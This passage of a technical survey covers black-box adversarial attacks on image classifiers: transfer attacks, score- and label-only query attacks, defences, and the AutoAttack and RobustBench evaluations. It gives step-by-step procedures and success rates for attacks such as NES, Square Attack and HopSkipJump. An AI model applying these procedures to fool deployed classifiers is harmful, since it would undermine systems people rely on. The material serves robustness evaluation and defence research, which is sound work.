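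In the linear example from earlier sections, the target's weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the substitute's are (0.9, −0.7, −0.1). The cosine between them is 0.93, so an ℓ2 transfer attack needs a budget of 0.56 to flip the decision, compared with 0.52 for an attacker who knows the target's weights. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack uses only the signs of the substitute's weights, and one of the three is wrong, so the transfer attack has 71% of the white-box effect. The same pair of models can therefore look more or less similar depending on the norm.

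The third quantity in this account is how much the substitute's loss varies from one training run to another. One way to measure it is the variance of the loss at a fixed input over substitutes trained on different samples $D$ of the data:

$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat L_D(x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat L_D(x,y)\big]^2.$$

If $V$ is large, the maximum the attacker finds is probably due to randomness in one training run, and the target is unlikely to share it. Averaging the losses of $K$ substitutes divides the variance by $K$ if the losses vary independently. This may partly explain why attacks on several models at once transfer better, although substitutes trained on the same images are far from independent.

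Djilani and colleagues list ten theories of transfer. According to others on the list, the regions of adversarial inputs around an image overlap between models, or different models learn the same faint patterns, which predict the label but are invisible to people. The theories don't exclude one another, but the evidence for them is limited. By Djilani and colleagues' account, five of the ten rest only on experiments with undefended targets, and the main evidence for gradient similarity came from small networks on MNIST.

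Djilani and colleagues tested gradient alignment on modern ImageNet models by computing the cosine between the loss gradients of substitutes and targets on 1,000 images. Robust targets aligned better with robust substitutes than with undefended ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. The formula therefore predicts that robust substitutes will attack robust targets more successfully, and the attack results agree.

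### Undefended and robust substitutes

The benchmark *RobustBlack* (Djilani and colleagues, revised February 2026) tests 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Nine of the attacks use only transfer, two use only queries, and two, BASES and TREMBA, combine substitutes with queries. BASES attacks a weighted average of several substitutes and adjusts the weights based on the target's outputs.

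The LGV attack retrains a substitute for a few epochs at a high learning rate, saves the weights along the way and attacks the saved versions together. As mentioned in the previous section, its success rate fell from 87.39% against an undefended ResNet-50 to 2.17% against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a smaller network. The difference in architecture hardly matters, since the success rate fell similarly, from 90.11% to 1.33%, in a separate experiment where both networks were ResNet-50s.

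Djilani and colleagues ran all these attacks with undefended substitutes, then repeated them with robust ones. For the attacks that need a single substitute, they kept the architecture the same by comparing an undefended and a robust WideResNet-101-2. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate with undefended substitutes, then with robust ones. The table also includes AutoAttack, whose gradient attacks have full access to the target, for comparison. Swin-L is a transformer and ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network, both adversarially trained with heavy data augmentation. The mixed ensemble combines a robust model with an undefended one.

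| Target | AutoAttack | Momentum attack | LGV | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | – | 51.62% → 15.96% | 87.39% → 81.34% | 81.08% → 17.94% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 0.98% → 12.44% | 2.17% → 2.78% | 2.36% → 11.95% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 0.60% → 9.67% | 1.05% → 1.60% | 1.16% → 12.02% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 0.51% → 8.94% | 1.10% → 1.57% | 1.26% → 12.55% |
| Mixed ensemble | 25.48% | 2.00% → 7.59% | 2.57% → 4.90% | 4.77% → 11.77% |

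Using a robust substitute made attacks more successful against every robust target in the table but less successful against the undefended one. The average gain over eleven attacks and four robust targets was about 6.5 percentage points (the paper gives both 6.49 and 6.42), while the average loss against the undefended ResNet-50 was 35 points. Djilani and colleagues suggest that attacks on an undefended substitute exploit errors that undefended networks share and that adversarial training removes. Attacks on a robust substitute have to find errors that remain after such training, and other robust models are more likely to share those.

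The choice of substitute can change which target looks safer. With undefended substitutes, BASES fooled the mixed ensemble almost four times as often as it fooled Swin-L. With robust substitutes, it fooled the ensemble slightly less often than Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues think the ensemble does worse against undefended substitutes because its undefended half resembles them.

The gain for BASES on Swin-L may partly reflect how similar one of its robust substitutes was to the target. That substitute, Swin-B, is a smaller model of the same family, trained by the same group. But the momentum attack went from 0.51% to 8.94% with a robust substitute that had a different architecture and came from a different group, which suggests that most of the gain doesn't depend on having such a similar substitute.

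### Choosing a substitute

Against a robust target, changing the substitute can help more than strengthening the attack. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the computation for the BASES attack with undefended substitutes, its success rate against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 stayed below 3%. Raising the perturbation budget helped more. The momentum attack fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-18 on 12.4% of images with an undefended substitute and a budget of 16/255, but it reached the same rate at 4/255 with a robust substitute.

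LGV is the exception in the table, because a robust starting model barely improved it. Djilani and colleagues attacked the substitutes themselves and found that LGV's retraining at a high learning rate had destroyed their robustness. All ten versions they checked had a robust accuracy of 0%. GHOST, which randomly changes the connections that skip layers and needs no retraining, produced versions of the same model that kept an average robust accuracy of 51.54%, and its success on Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. An evaluator should therefore measure a substitute's robustness after any such modification, before crafting the examples.

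Robust substitutes may not always be worse against undefended targets. In Jiang and Chen's experiments in the previous section, an adversarially trained substitute gave a higher average success rate than an undefended substitute over four ImageNet targets. Their budget was 16/255, four times that of Djilani and colleagues, and their substitute may have been less robust. Djilani and colleagues say they concentrated on extremely robust models and left mild adversarial training to other work.

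An evaluator who doesn't know how robust the target is should use at least one undefended and one robust substitute, and count an image as broken if an attack from any of them succeeds. The evaluator should also name the substitutes and their training data, because readers can't interpret a result like "2% attack success" without them.

### Attackers with more data

A target can also look weaker or stronger depending on how much of the training data the attacker has. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine published defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST against attackers who had 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Each attacker trained a small convolutional substitute on the defended classifier's labels, using the method from the previous section.

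The table gives the accuracy of four defences and an undefended network on CIFAR-10 images altered by the momentum attack. Error-correcting codes represent each class by a string of outputs from several networks. K-winners-take-all changes the network's activation function so that its gradients are of little use to an attacker. Odds adds noise to the input and tests whether the logits shift suspiciously. Buffer zones uses eight classifiers, each with its own secret image transformation, and rejects any input on which they disagree.

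| Share of training images | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 79.3% | 59.7% | 42.6% | 39.2% | 25.9% |
| Error-correcting codes | 93.3% | 41.4% | 28.1% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| K-winners-take-all | 77.5% | 33.9% | 18.5% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Odds | 89.7% | 75.8% | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| Buffer zones | 99.3% | 97.1% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 92.6% |

When the attacker has 1% of the training data, or 500 images, accuracy with error-correcting codes is 14 points higher than with no defence, but when the attacker has 25%, it is 18 points lower. An evaluator who tested only the weakest attacker would therefore have recommended a defence that fails against attackers with more data. On Fashion-MNIST, the attacker needed less data. The undefended network's accuracy fell from 47.5% to 13.5% as the attacker's share of the training set rose from 1% to 25%, and changed little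 at 50% or 75%.

Against the attacker with all the data, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points on each dataset. Odds and buffer zones did better on CIFAR-10, but Odds lowered clean accuracy by 21 points and buffer zones by 17. Both can reject an input as adversarial, and a rejection counts as a successful defence. Rejections also weakened the attack, because the attacker didn't train the substitute on rejected images. Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether a substitute that learned from the rejections would do better.

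Mahmood and colleagues note that other researchers had already exposed flaws in Odds with a white-box attack designed for its statistical test, so the 57.8% for Odds is also not an estimate of its robust accuracy.

### Comparing transfer attacks with direct access

*RobustBlack* allows a direct comparison on the same targets at the same budget. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the best pure transfer attack through an undefended substitute succeeded on 2.17% of images. The best through a robust substitute succeeded on 14.40%. This was ADMIX, which blends small portions of other pictures into the image while computing gradients. AutoAttack succeeded on 50.53%, so an evaluator who had run only the first attack would have wrongly concluded that about 98% of the images were safe.

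A low transfer success rate therefore cannot show that a classifier is robust. In the formula above, the target's loss rises little if its gradient is small or if the substitute's gradient is poorly aligned with it, and we cannot tell which from the success rate alone. Even a small gradient does not prove robustness, because rescaling the logits can produce one. An attacker with a better substitute, or with the target's parameters, may succeed where the first attack failed. A high success rate does show that the classifier is not robust.

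Djilani and colleagues claim, conversely, that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. Among their nine defended models, those that resisted AutoAttack better mostly also resisted black-box attacks better. AutoAttack's success rate was 50.53% on the ResNet-18 and 25.98% on Swin-L, while that of Square, a query attack, was 20.58% and 8.65%. The claim holds by definition for true robustness, which covers every allowed perturbation regardless of which attack finds it.

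A model's robustness to AutoAttack only roughly predicts its robustness to black-box attacks. Among the most robust models, where AutoAttack's success ranged from about 25% to 28%, Djilani and colleagues found that greater robustness to AutoAttack brought no further improvement against black-box attacks. The mixed ensemble was the most robust of the nine models to AutoAttack, but it did worse than several of the others against attacks through undefended substitutes. Of two networks from the same group, ResNet-50 was more robust to AutoAttack than ResNet-18, but LGV fooled it slightly more often, at 2.92% against 2.27%. All nine models came from a leaderboard that had already tested them with AutoAttack, so the sample probably contains few defences that merely disable gradient attacks.

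The rule can fail badly for such defences. Mahmood and colleagues argue that white-box robustness doesn't automatically imply black-box robustness, because of gradient masking. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because Mahmood and colleagues are discussing robustness measured by a white-box attack that failed, while Djilani and colleagues' measurements were probably close to the true robustness.

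Many developers therefore run a transfer attack to check that their white-box result doesn't come from masked gradients. *Between-Class Adversarial Training for Improving Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification*, for example, describes a check that uses examples crafted with 20 steps of projected gradient descent on an undefended substitute. This can expose a defence that only hides an ordinary network's gradients. It is a weak check on an adversarially trained classifier, because examples from undefended substitutes rarely fool such classifiers anyway. Such a classifier could easily pass even if half its measured robustness came from masking.

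## Attacks that only query the target

A transfer attack is limited by the quality of its substitute model, but an attacker who can send inputs to the target doesn't need a substitute. They can alter an image, observe the target's output and use it to choose the next alteration. These query attacks need no gradients, so they also work on classifiers whose gradients are hidden or useless. The number of queries they need depends mostly on whether the target returns a score for each class or only the predicted label.

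### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient and run projected gradient descent with the estimate. The simplest method is finite differences. The attacker raises one input value by a small amount δ, queries the target, lowers the same value by δ, and queries again:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{g(x+\delta e_i) - g(x-\delta e_i)}{2\delta}.$$

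Here $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $g$ is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit of any wrong class. Many services return probabilities instead of logits, but $g$ can be computed from these too. The logarithm of a probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, so the constant cancels in the subtraction.

In the linear example from the first section, the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the score is 1.2. Raising the first value by δ = 0.01 gives a score of 1.22, and lowering it by the same amount gives 1.18. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by 2δ, or 0.02, gives 2, the true weight. Doing the same for the other two values recovers all three weights in six queries.

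A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient at two queries per value takes 6,144 queries, and ten gradient steps take 61,440. Bhagoji, He and colleagues reduced this in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* by splitting the values at random into groups of eight and changing the values in each group together. Each pair of queries then gives the average derivative for a group, which the attack uses for all eight values, so ten steps take 7,680 queries. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images on which ten steps fooled the classifier at a budget of 8/255.

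| Network | True gradients | Finite differences | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Trained on one-step adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Trained on multi-step adversarial examples | 57.3% | 54.6% | 42.4% |

Finite differences do almost as well as the true gradients. Grouping lowers the success rate very little on the first two networks but by 12 points on the most robust one. On an MNIST network trained on one-step examples, grouping cut the success rate from 76.5% to 27.5%. A shortcut that barely weakens an attack on an undefended network can therefore make a defended one look much more robust than it is.

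### Natural evolution strategies

ImageNet pictures make finite differences impractical, because one gradient for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels takes 536,406 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead used natural evolution strategies (NES), which move all the values at once in random directions:

1. Draw $n$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, with every entry from a standard normal distribution.
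2. For each direction, query the target at $x + \sigma u_i$ and at $x - \sigma u_i$, where σ is small.
3. Average the directions, weighting each by how much the score changed along it:

$$\hat\nabla g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(g(x+\sigma u_i) - g(x-\sigma u_i)\big)\,u_i.$$

4. Take a step along the sign of this estimate, project back into the budget and start again.

For small σ, the difference in step 3 is about $2\sigma\, u_i^\top \nabla g$, so directions aligned with the gradient get a large weight. The errors average out because the entries of $u_i$ are independent.

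The estimate is rough when $n$ is small. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between it and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, 50 directions (100 queries) give a cosine of 0.13. By the formula in the section on transfer, a step along this estimate achieves about 13% of what a step along the true gradient would. But computing the true gradient by finite differences takes 61 times as many queries, so the rough estimate makes about eight times as much progress per query.

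Ilyas and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks on an Inception v3 network, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate a single gradient by finite differences.

### Square Attack

Square Attack, a random search from 2020, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

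1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel of each stripe by either +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, pick +ε or −ε at random and set the change to that value throughout the square.
3. Query the target. Keep the new square if it reduces the gap between the correct class and its strongest competitor, and undo it otherwise.
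4. Repeat with new squares, which get smaller as the attack proceeds, until the target makes a mistake or the queries run out.

Each attempt takes one query, since the attacker already knows the score of the current image. The attack always changes every value by the full amount its budget allows, except where clipping to the valid pixel range reduces the change. The best attack on a linear classifier also uses the full budget for every value.

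Large jumps help where gradient steps get stuck. In the two-value example from the section on gradient attacks, PGD could get trapped at (−0.4, 0.4), where the score is 0.06 and every small move raises it. If the two values are colour channels of a single pixel, Square Attack draws a new sign for each and so jumps to one of four corners. The corner (0.4, −0.4) has a score of −0.34, so each attempt has a 1 in 4 chance of finding the adversarial example.

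This search needs few queries to fool undefended networks. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, used it to fool a ResNet-18 on all 9,498 CIFAR-10 images they tested, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a median of 67 queries. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05, the median was 31 queries for Inception v3 and 102 for a vision transformer. Krone and colleagues think the starting pattern suits convolutional networks better than transformers.

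### When the target returns only a label

Small changes to an image usually leave its label the same, so an attacker who sees only the label can't tell which of them help. Near the decision boundary, small changes can flip the label. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the target already misclassifies and look for misclassified images closer to the original.

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) describes the Boundary Attack, the simplest method of this kind. For a targeted attack, it starts from an image of the target class. In each round it takes a small random step sideways, keeping its distance from the original image, and then a small step towards the original. It keeps a move only if the target model still gives the wrong label. The final changes can be as small as those of a white-box attack, but finding them typically takes hundreds of thousands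 of queries.

HopSkipJump, from 2020, gets more out of each label by using many of them to estimate the direction of the boundary. One round has three parts:

1. Run a binary search along the line between the current misclassified input and the original, to find a point $x_b$ just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Query many small random moves $\delta u_i$ from that point. Let $\phi_i$ be +1 if the target still gives the wrong label and −1 if it gives the right one. The average of $\phi_i u_i$ points roughly straight away from the correct class's region.
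3. Take a step in that direction, further into the misclassified region, and return to part 1.

The linear classifier from earlier puts the original input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) in class A. The attacker starts from (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), which has a score of −0.6 and the label B. Binary search finds the boundary two thirds of the way from the original to this input, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.589 from the original. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the distance between the two inputs. If the attacker then estimates the direction perfectly, takes a step of length 0.3 and searches again, the distance falls to 0.551. Further rounds bring it close to the true minimum of 0.524.

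Ilyas and colleagues measured how much harder their attack became without the classifier's scores. When the classifier returned only a label, they made many randomly perturbed copies of the image and used the share that received the target label as a score.

| What the target returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
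| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row covers only 100 images. It is also specific to this attack, and label-only methods have become much cheaper since.

### Letting a substitute suggest directions

The Boundary Attack wastes most of its queries on random directions that lead nowhere. A substitute model can suggest better ones, even if it isn't similar enough to the target for a transfer attack to work. Brunner and colleagues compute the substitute's gradient, remove the part that points towards or away from the original image, and mix the rest into each random sideways step:

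$$\eta' = (1-w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{\text{sub}}.$$

Here η is the random direction, $\eta_{\text{sub}}$ is the substitute's suggestion, and both have length 1. They found that $w$ of at most 0.5 generally works well. If the suggestion is bad, the attacker can tell from the target's labels and rejects the step, while the random part keeps exploring other directions. A poor substitute therefore slows this attack, whereas it can make a pure transfer attack fail completely.

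Brunner and colleagues also tried two changes that need no substitute model. They drew smooth noise patterns instead of independent noise at each pixel, and they concentrated the perturbation where the current image differs most from the original. The table shows what share of 1,000 targeted attacks on an ImageNet network succeeded within a given number of queries.

| Attack | 500 queries | 2,500 | 15,000 |
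|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer only | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| Boundary Attack | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| With substitute | 2% | 10% | 38% |
| With smooth noise and concentration | 4% | 25% | 80% |
| With all three | 4% | 29% | 85% |

The transfer attack is ahead at 500 queries but barely improves after that, because it makes almost no use of its failed attempts. The substitute adds about five points at 15,000 queries, much less than the other two changes. Success here means an ℓ2 distance below 25.89, the length of a change that moves every value by 0.05. This limit is looser than the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 in Ilyas and colleagues' tests, so the query counts aren't directly comparable.

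Some hybrids depend more on the substitute. BASES, from the previous section, uses queries only to reweight its substitutes. TREMBA trains a network to generate perturbations that fool substitutes, then uses NES to search that network's small input space. Djilani and colleagues found that TREMBA fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 89.56% of images but an adversarially trained one on 3.56%. Quadrupling its query budget raised the second figure to 5.24%. This may be because extra queries can't find a perturbation that the generator can't produce, whereas Brunner and colleagues' attack can still move in any direction.

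### What a query budget means

A query budget can be converted into a price. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, an attack with 1,000 queries costs a couple of dollars at most, one with 100,000 about $240, and one with a million about $2,400.

A score-based attack usually needs fewer than 1,000 queries to fool an undefended image classifier, but 1,000 are far too few to measure the robustness of an adversarially trained one. Djilani and colleagues ran Square Attack and the label-only attack SignFlip on robust ImageNet models, with 1,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table compares the two attacks' success rates with AutoAttack's.

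| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack (scores) | SignFlip (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% |

Square Attack fooled these models only about a third as often as AutoAttack, and SignFlip less than a tenth as often.

A larger query budget can narrow this gap. In September 2026, Krone and colleagues tested their score-based attack, RIBA, on one of the top CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard. RIBA trains a small network to predict which perturbations will work, so it can improve its guesses many times between queries. With up to 10,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 8/255, it fooled the model on 18% of the images. PGD with 10,000 steps and full access to the gradients also reached 18%. The sample was only 100 images,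 which gives a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and PGD isn't the strongest white-box attack. The result is still some evidence that hiding this model's gradients would give it little protection against an attacker who can make thousands of queries per image.

RIBA took a median of 414 queries and a mean of 1,117, but both figures cover only the 18 successes. The other 82 images used all 10,000 queries each, so the whole experiment took about 840,000 queries, or roughly 47,000 per adversarial example. An attacker who doesn't mind which images are misclassified could use far fewer queries per success by stopping at 414 on each image. The attack would still succeed on about nine images, for at most 41,400 queries in total, or around 4,600 per adversarial example.

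The average number of queries per successful attack can fall when a classifier gets harder to attack, because the attack may then succeed only on the easiest images. Reporting the attack used and its success rate at several query limits, such as 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, is more informative. A claim about robustness at 1,000 queries can become outdated if a better attack needs fewer queries.

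Evaluators who test their own classifier pay only for computing time, so they can make many more queries. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) used a million queries on a robust MNIST classifier, and cites earlier work that used the same number in 50 restarts of Square Attack with 20,000 queries each. Such a test gives some evidence of the classifier's robustness, but little about what an outsider could do through a service that limits access.

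A service might also stop an attacker long before 1,000 queries by looking for suspicious sequences of similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports a detector that recognised attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The tests ran standard attacks, such as the Boundary Attack and Square Attack, on 20 images each. An attacker who knows about the detector could spread the queries over several accounts or make them less alike, so these averages are not a safe query limit for a threat model.

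### Noise and altered scores

Defenders can also make each answer less useful. Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities to two decimal places, which reduced the success rate of their gradient-estimation attacks to at most 28.0%, but they kept the attack settings the same. In the linear example, the top probability is 0.77. With δ = 0.01, the rounded values give derivative estimates of about 2.8, 0 and 0, so the attacker loses two of the three signs. With δ = 0.1, the rounded values differ enough for the attacker to recover all three.

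Random noise makes random search accept bad steps and reject good ones. Suppose the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit. Comparing two images takes four noisy logits, so the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 2. If a step really reduces the gap by 1, the attacker sees an improvement only 69% of the time. Querying each image 11 times and averaging raises this to 95%. If the step reduces the gap by just 0.1, reaching 95% takes about 1,100 queries per image. Noise can therefore greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs without changing the network's weights or fixing the weaknesses in them.

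In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) compared several such defences on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. They gave Square Attack 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05.

| Defence | Loss of clean accuracy | Square Attack success | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.38% | 112 |
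| Noise added to the input | 1% | 80.52% | 179 |
| Noise added to the logits | 0.6% | 64.09% | 114 |
| Logits multiplied by a random factor | 0% | 47.31% | 91 |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 30.71% | 11 |

Gradient confusion is Javeri and colleagues' own method. For each query, it searches for nearby probabilities that would lead the attacker in a wrong direction, and returns those instead of the true ones. It involves no randomness, so averaging repeated queries doesn't help the attacker. The defence stopped most attacks, but the last column can make it look weak, because the attacks that succeeded took a tenth as many queries as on the undefended network.

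This is a considerable obstacle for an attacker who relies on scores and has only 1,000 queries. But gradient confusion never changes the top label, so the defended classifier is exactly as robust as the original, as with the rescaled logits in the section on gradient attacks. Square Attack fooled the original on 99.38% of images, so the robust accuracy of both is below 1% at this budget. A label-only attack would work equally well with or without the defence.

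## Standard attack suites and leaderboards

Every attack described so far fails badly against some classifier. Projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss made the Atzmon classifier look almost twice as robust as it was, and Square Attack succeeded on fewer than a third of images once gradient confusion had distorted the scores. Evaluators can reduce the risk of overestimating robustness by running several different attacks. However, the developers of the defence usually choose and tune those attacks, and they may stop looking for a better one once their defence looks robust.

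Croce and Hein wanted to remove these choices. They found that researchers could overstate robustness even when they tried to follow published guidelines, such as those by Carlini and colleagues, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without retuning for each new defence. In 2020 they released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with the same settings for every classifier, dataset and norm. The user supplies only the model, the test images, the norm and the budget.

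### What AutoAttack runs

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss | 1, untargeted | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD on the DLR loss | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| FAB, the minimum-norm attack | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are again the wrong classes with the highest logits, which leaves 990 wrong classes untargeted on ImageNet. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

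Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining such different methods. Some classifiers resist one or two of the attacks almost completely, but at least one of the four always worked well in the paper's tests. Attacks with similar success rates also often succeed on different images.

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones, so the amount of computation depends on how many images each attack fails to fool the classifier on. Scionis and colleagues counted forward and backward passes through the network and found an average of 192 per image on a classifier with a robust accuracy of zero, and 7,566 on one with a robust accuracy of 77.1%. These figures imply that an image that survives every attack takes nearly 10,000 passes, about half of them for Square Attack.

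### The test on published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them presented at leading conferences. For 49 of these, all deterministic, they compared the robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the figure the developers had reported. AutoAttack's figure was lower for all but one or two (the paper gives both counts). It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points lower for eight. One clear exception was the CIFAR-10 defence whose developers had used 180 restarts, for which AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher.

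The table shows why one attack isn't enough. It gives the accuracy of five classifiers under each attack. The classifiers are Carmon, Kim, Xiao, Pang and Mądry, each named after the first author on the paper that proposed it. The ℓ∞ budget is about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Classifier | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Developers' figure |
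|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| Kim, CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 35.9% | 35.4% | 61.3% | 34.2% | 57.2% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

The three gradient attacks give similar results on Carmon's classifier, which uses adversarial training with extra data. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left Pang's classifier with 89.5% accuracy, while two other attacks reduced its accuracy on the same images to zero. On Xiao's classifier, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.3%, and Square Attack lowered it more than any gradient attack did.

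Targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks. Run alone, it found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 45 of the 49 classifiers, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. It was always less than 12 points worse than the best of the four, while each of the others was at least 58 points worse on some classifier. It is probably the best choice for an evaluator with time for only one attack, except on MNIST, where Square Attack was usually the strongest.

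Some developers had tested only a subset of the images, which could explain small differences from their figures but not falls of 30 points. Several defences that developers had described as the most robust available were considerably less robust than the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had published in 2017. The overall results might have been even worse if Croce and Hein could have tested every model they requested, but some developers didn't reply or couldn't provide theirs.

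AutoAttack's estimate for one MNIST classifier was at most 0.64 points above the true robust accuracy. The developers had trained the classifier for provable robustness and had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%. The developers' own attack had given 96.38%, at least 2.4 points too high. This doesn't show that AutoAttack is as accurate on other classifiers, because networks trained for certification may be unusually easy to attack well.

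Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense". They don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack, so a classifier that passes may still need to be tested with others.

### Classifiers with random predictions

Some defences add randomness to each prediction, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. An attack can then follow a gradient that reflects one random draw, or count a success on an image that the classifier labels correctly on the next run.

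Croce and Hein use a modified suite for randomised classifiers. At each Auto-PGD step, they average 20 computations of the gradient. They run Auto-PGD once with each loss and use only untargeted attacks, because untargeted cross-entropy worked best on these classifiers. Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the average score over 20 predictions, and it stops after 1,000 iterations to save time. They leave out FAB because it works poorly on randomised classifiers. They repeat the measurement five times and report the mean.

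They tested nine combinations of randomised classifier and budget. In every case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 points. One defence, which also used adversarial training, had a robust accuracy of 26.3% rather than the reported 52.8%. The standard deviation over the five runs was always below one point, so randomness in the predictions can't explain these differences.

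### How RobustBench works

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted classifiers and ranks them on a public website, with a separate leaderboard for each dataset and type of change to the input. Developers submit a classifier by filling in a template in the project's code repository. They can also add it to a collection of downloadable models so that anyone can attack it. One function call runs the standard evaluation and returns the clean accuracy and the measured robust accuracy.

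Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that AutoAttack can be expected to evaluate well. A classifier's gradients must generally be non-zero, its predictions must not involve randomness, and it must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. AutoAttack also warns users when a classifier violates these conditions, which helps those who don't intend to submit their results.

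Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee an accurate result, so Croce and colleagues also record other evaluations, including attacks designed for one particular defence. A separate column gives the worst-case robust accuracy across AutoAttack and all of these evaluations. The figure in this column, not the AutoAttack score, is the best available estimate.

For most classifiers on the leaderboard, the two columns differ very little. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) lists ℓ∞ results from January 2022 for 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the columns never differ by more than 0.15 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers have probably put little effort into designing attacks for individual entries. When Yu and colleagues designed one for a defence with extra "dummy" output classes, they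 lowered its robust accuracy from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%.

Measured robustness has risen steadily under this test. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best classifier in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation kept 59.5% accuracy. The leader in January 2022 kept 66.6%, and the most robust leaderboard classifier in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison kept 75.3%. These classifiers faced largely the same attacks, so the results are much better evidence of progress than developers' own figures.

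*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the test is unrealistically strong. At a budget of 8/255, simple detectors recognised almost all the images that AutoAttack had altered, so a system that rejected suspicious inputs would have stopped most of these attacks. But AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that fool both it and the classifier, and the reported detection rates don't show how often that would succeed. The objection is still a fair warning against treating a low robust accuracy as the failure rate of a whole deployed system.

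Similar benchmarks are appearing for other kinds of input. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences. Its main experiments use only 100 videos, so small differences between classifiers could easily be due to chance.

### Building a suite automatically

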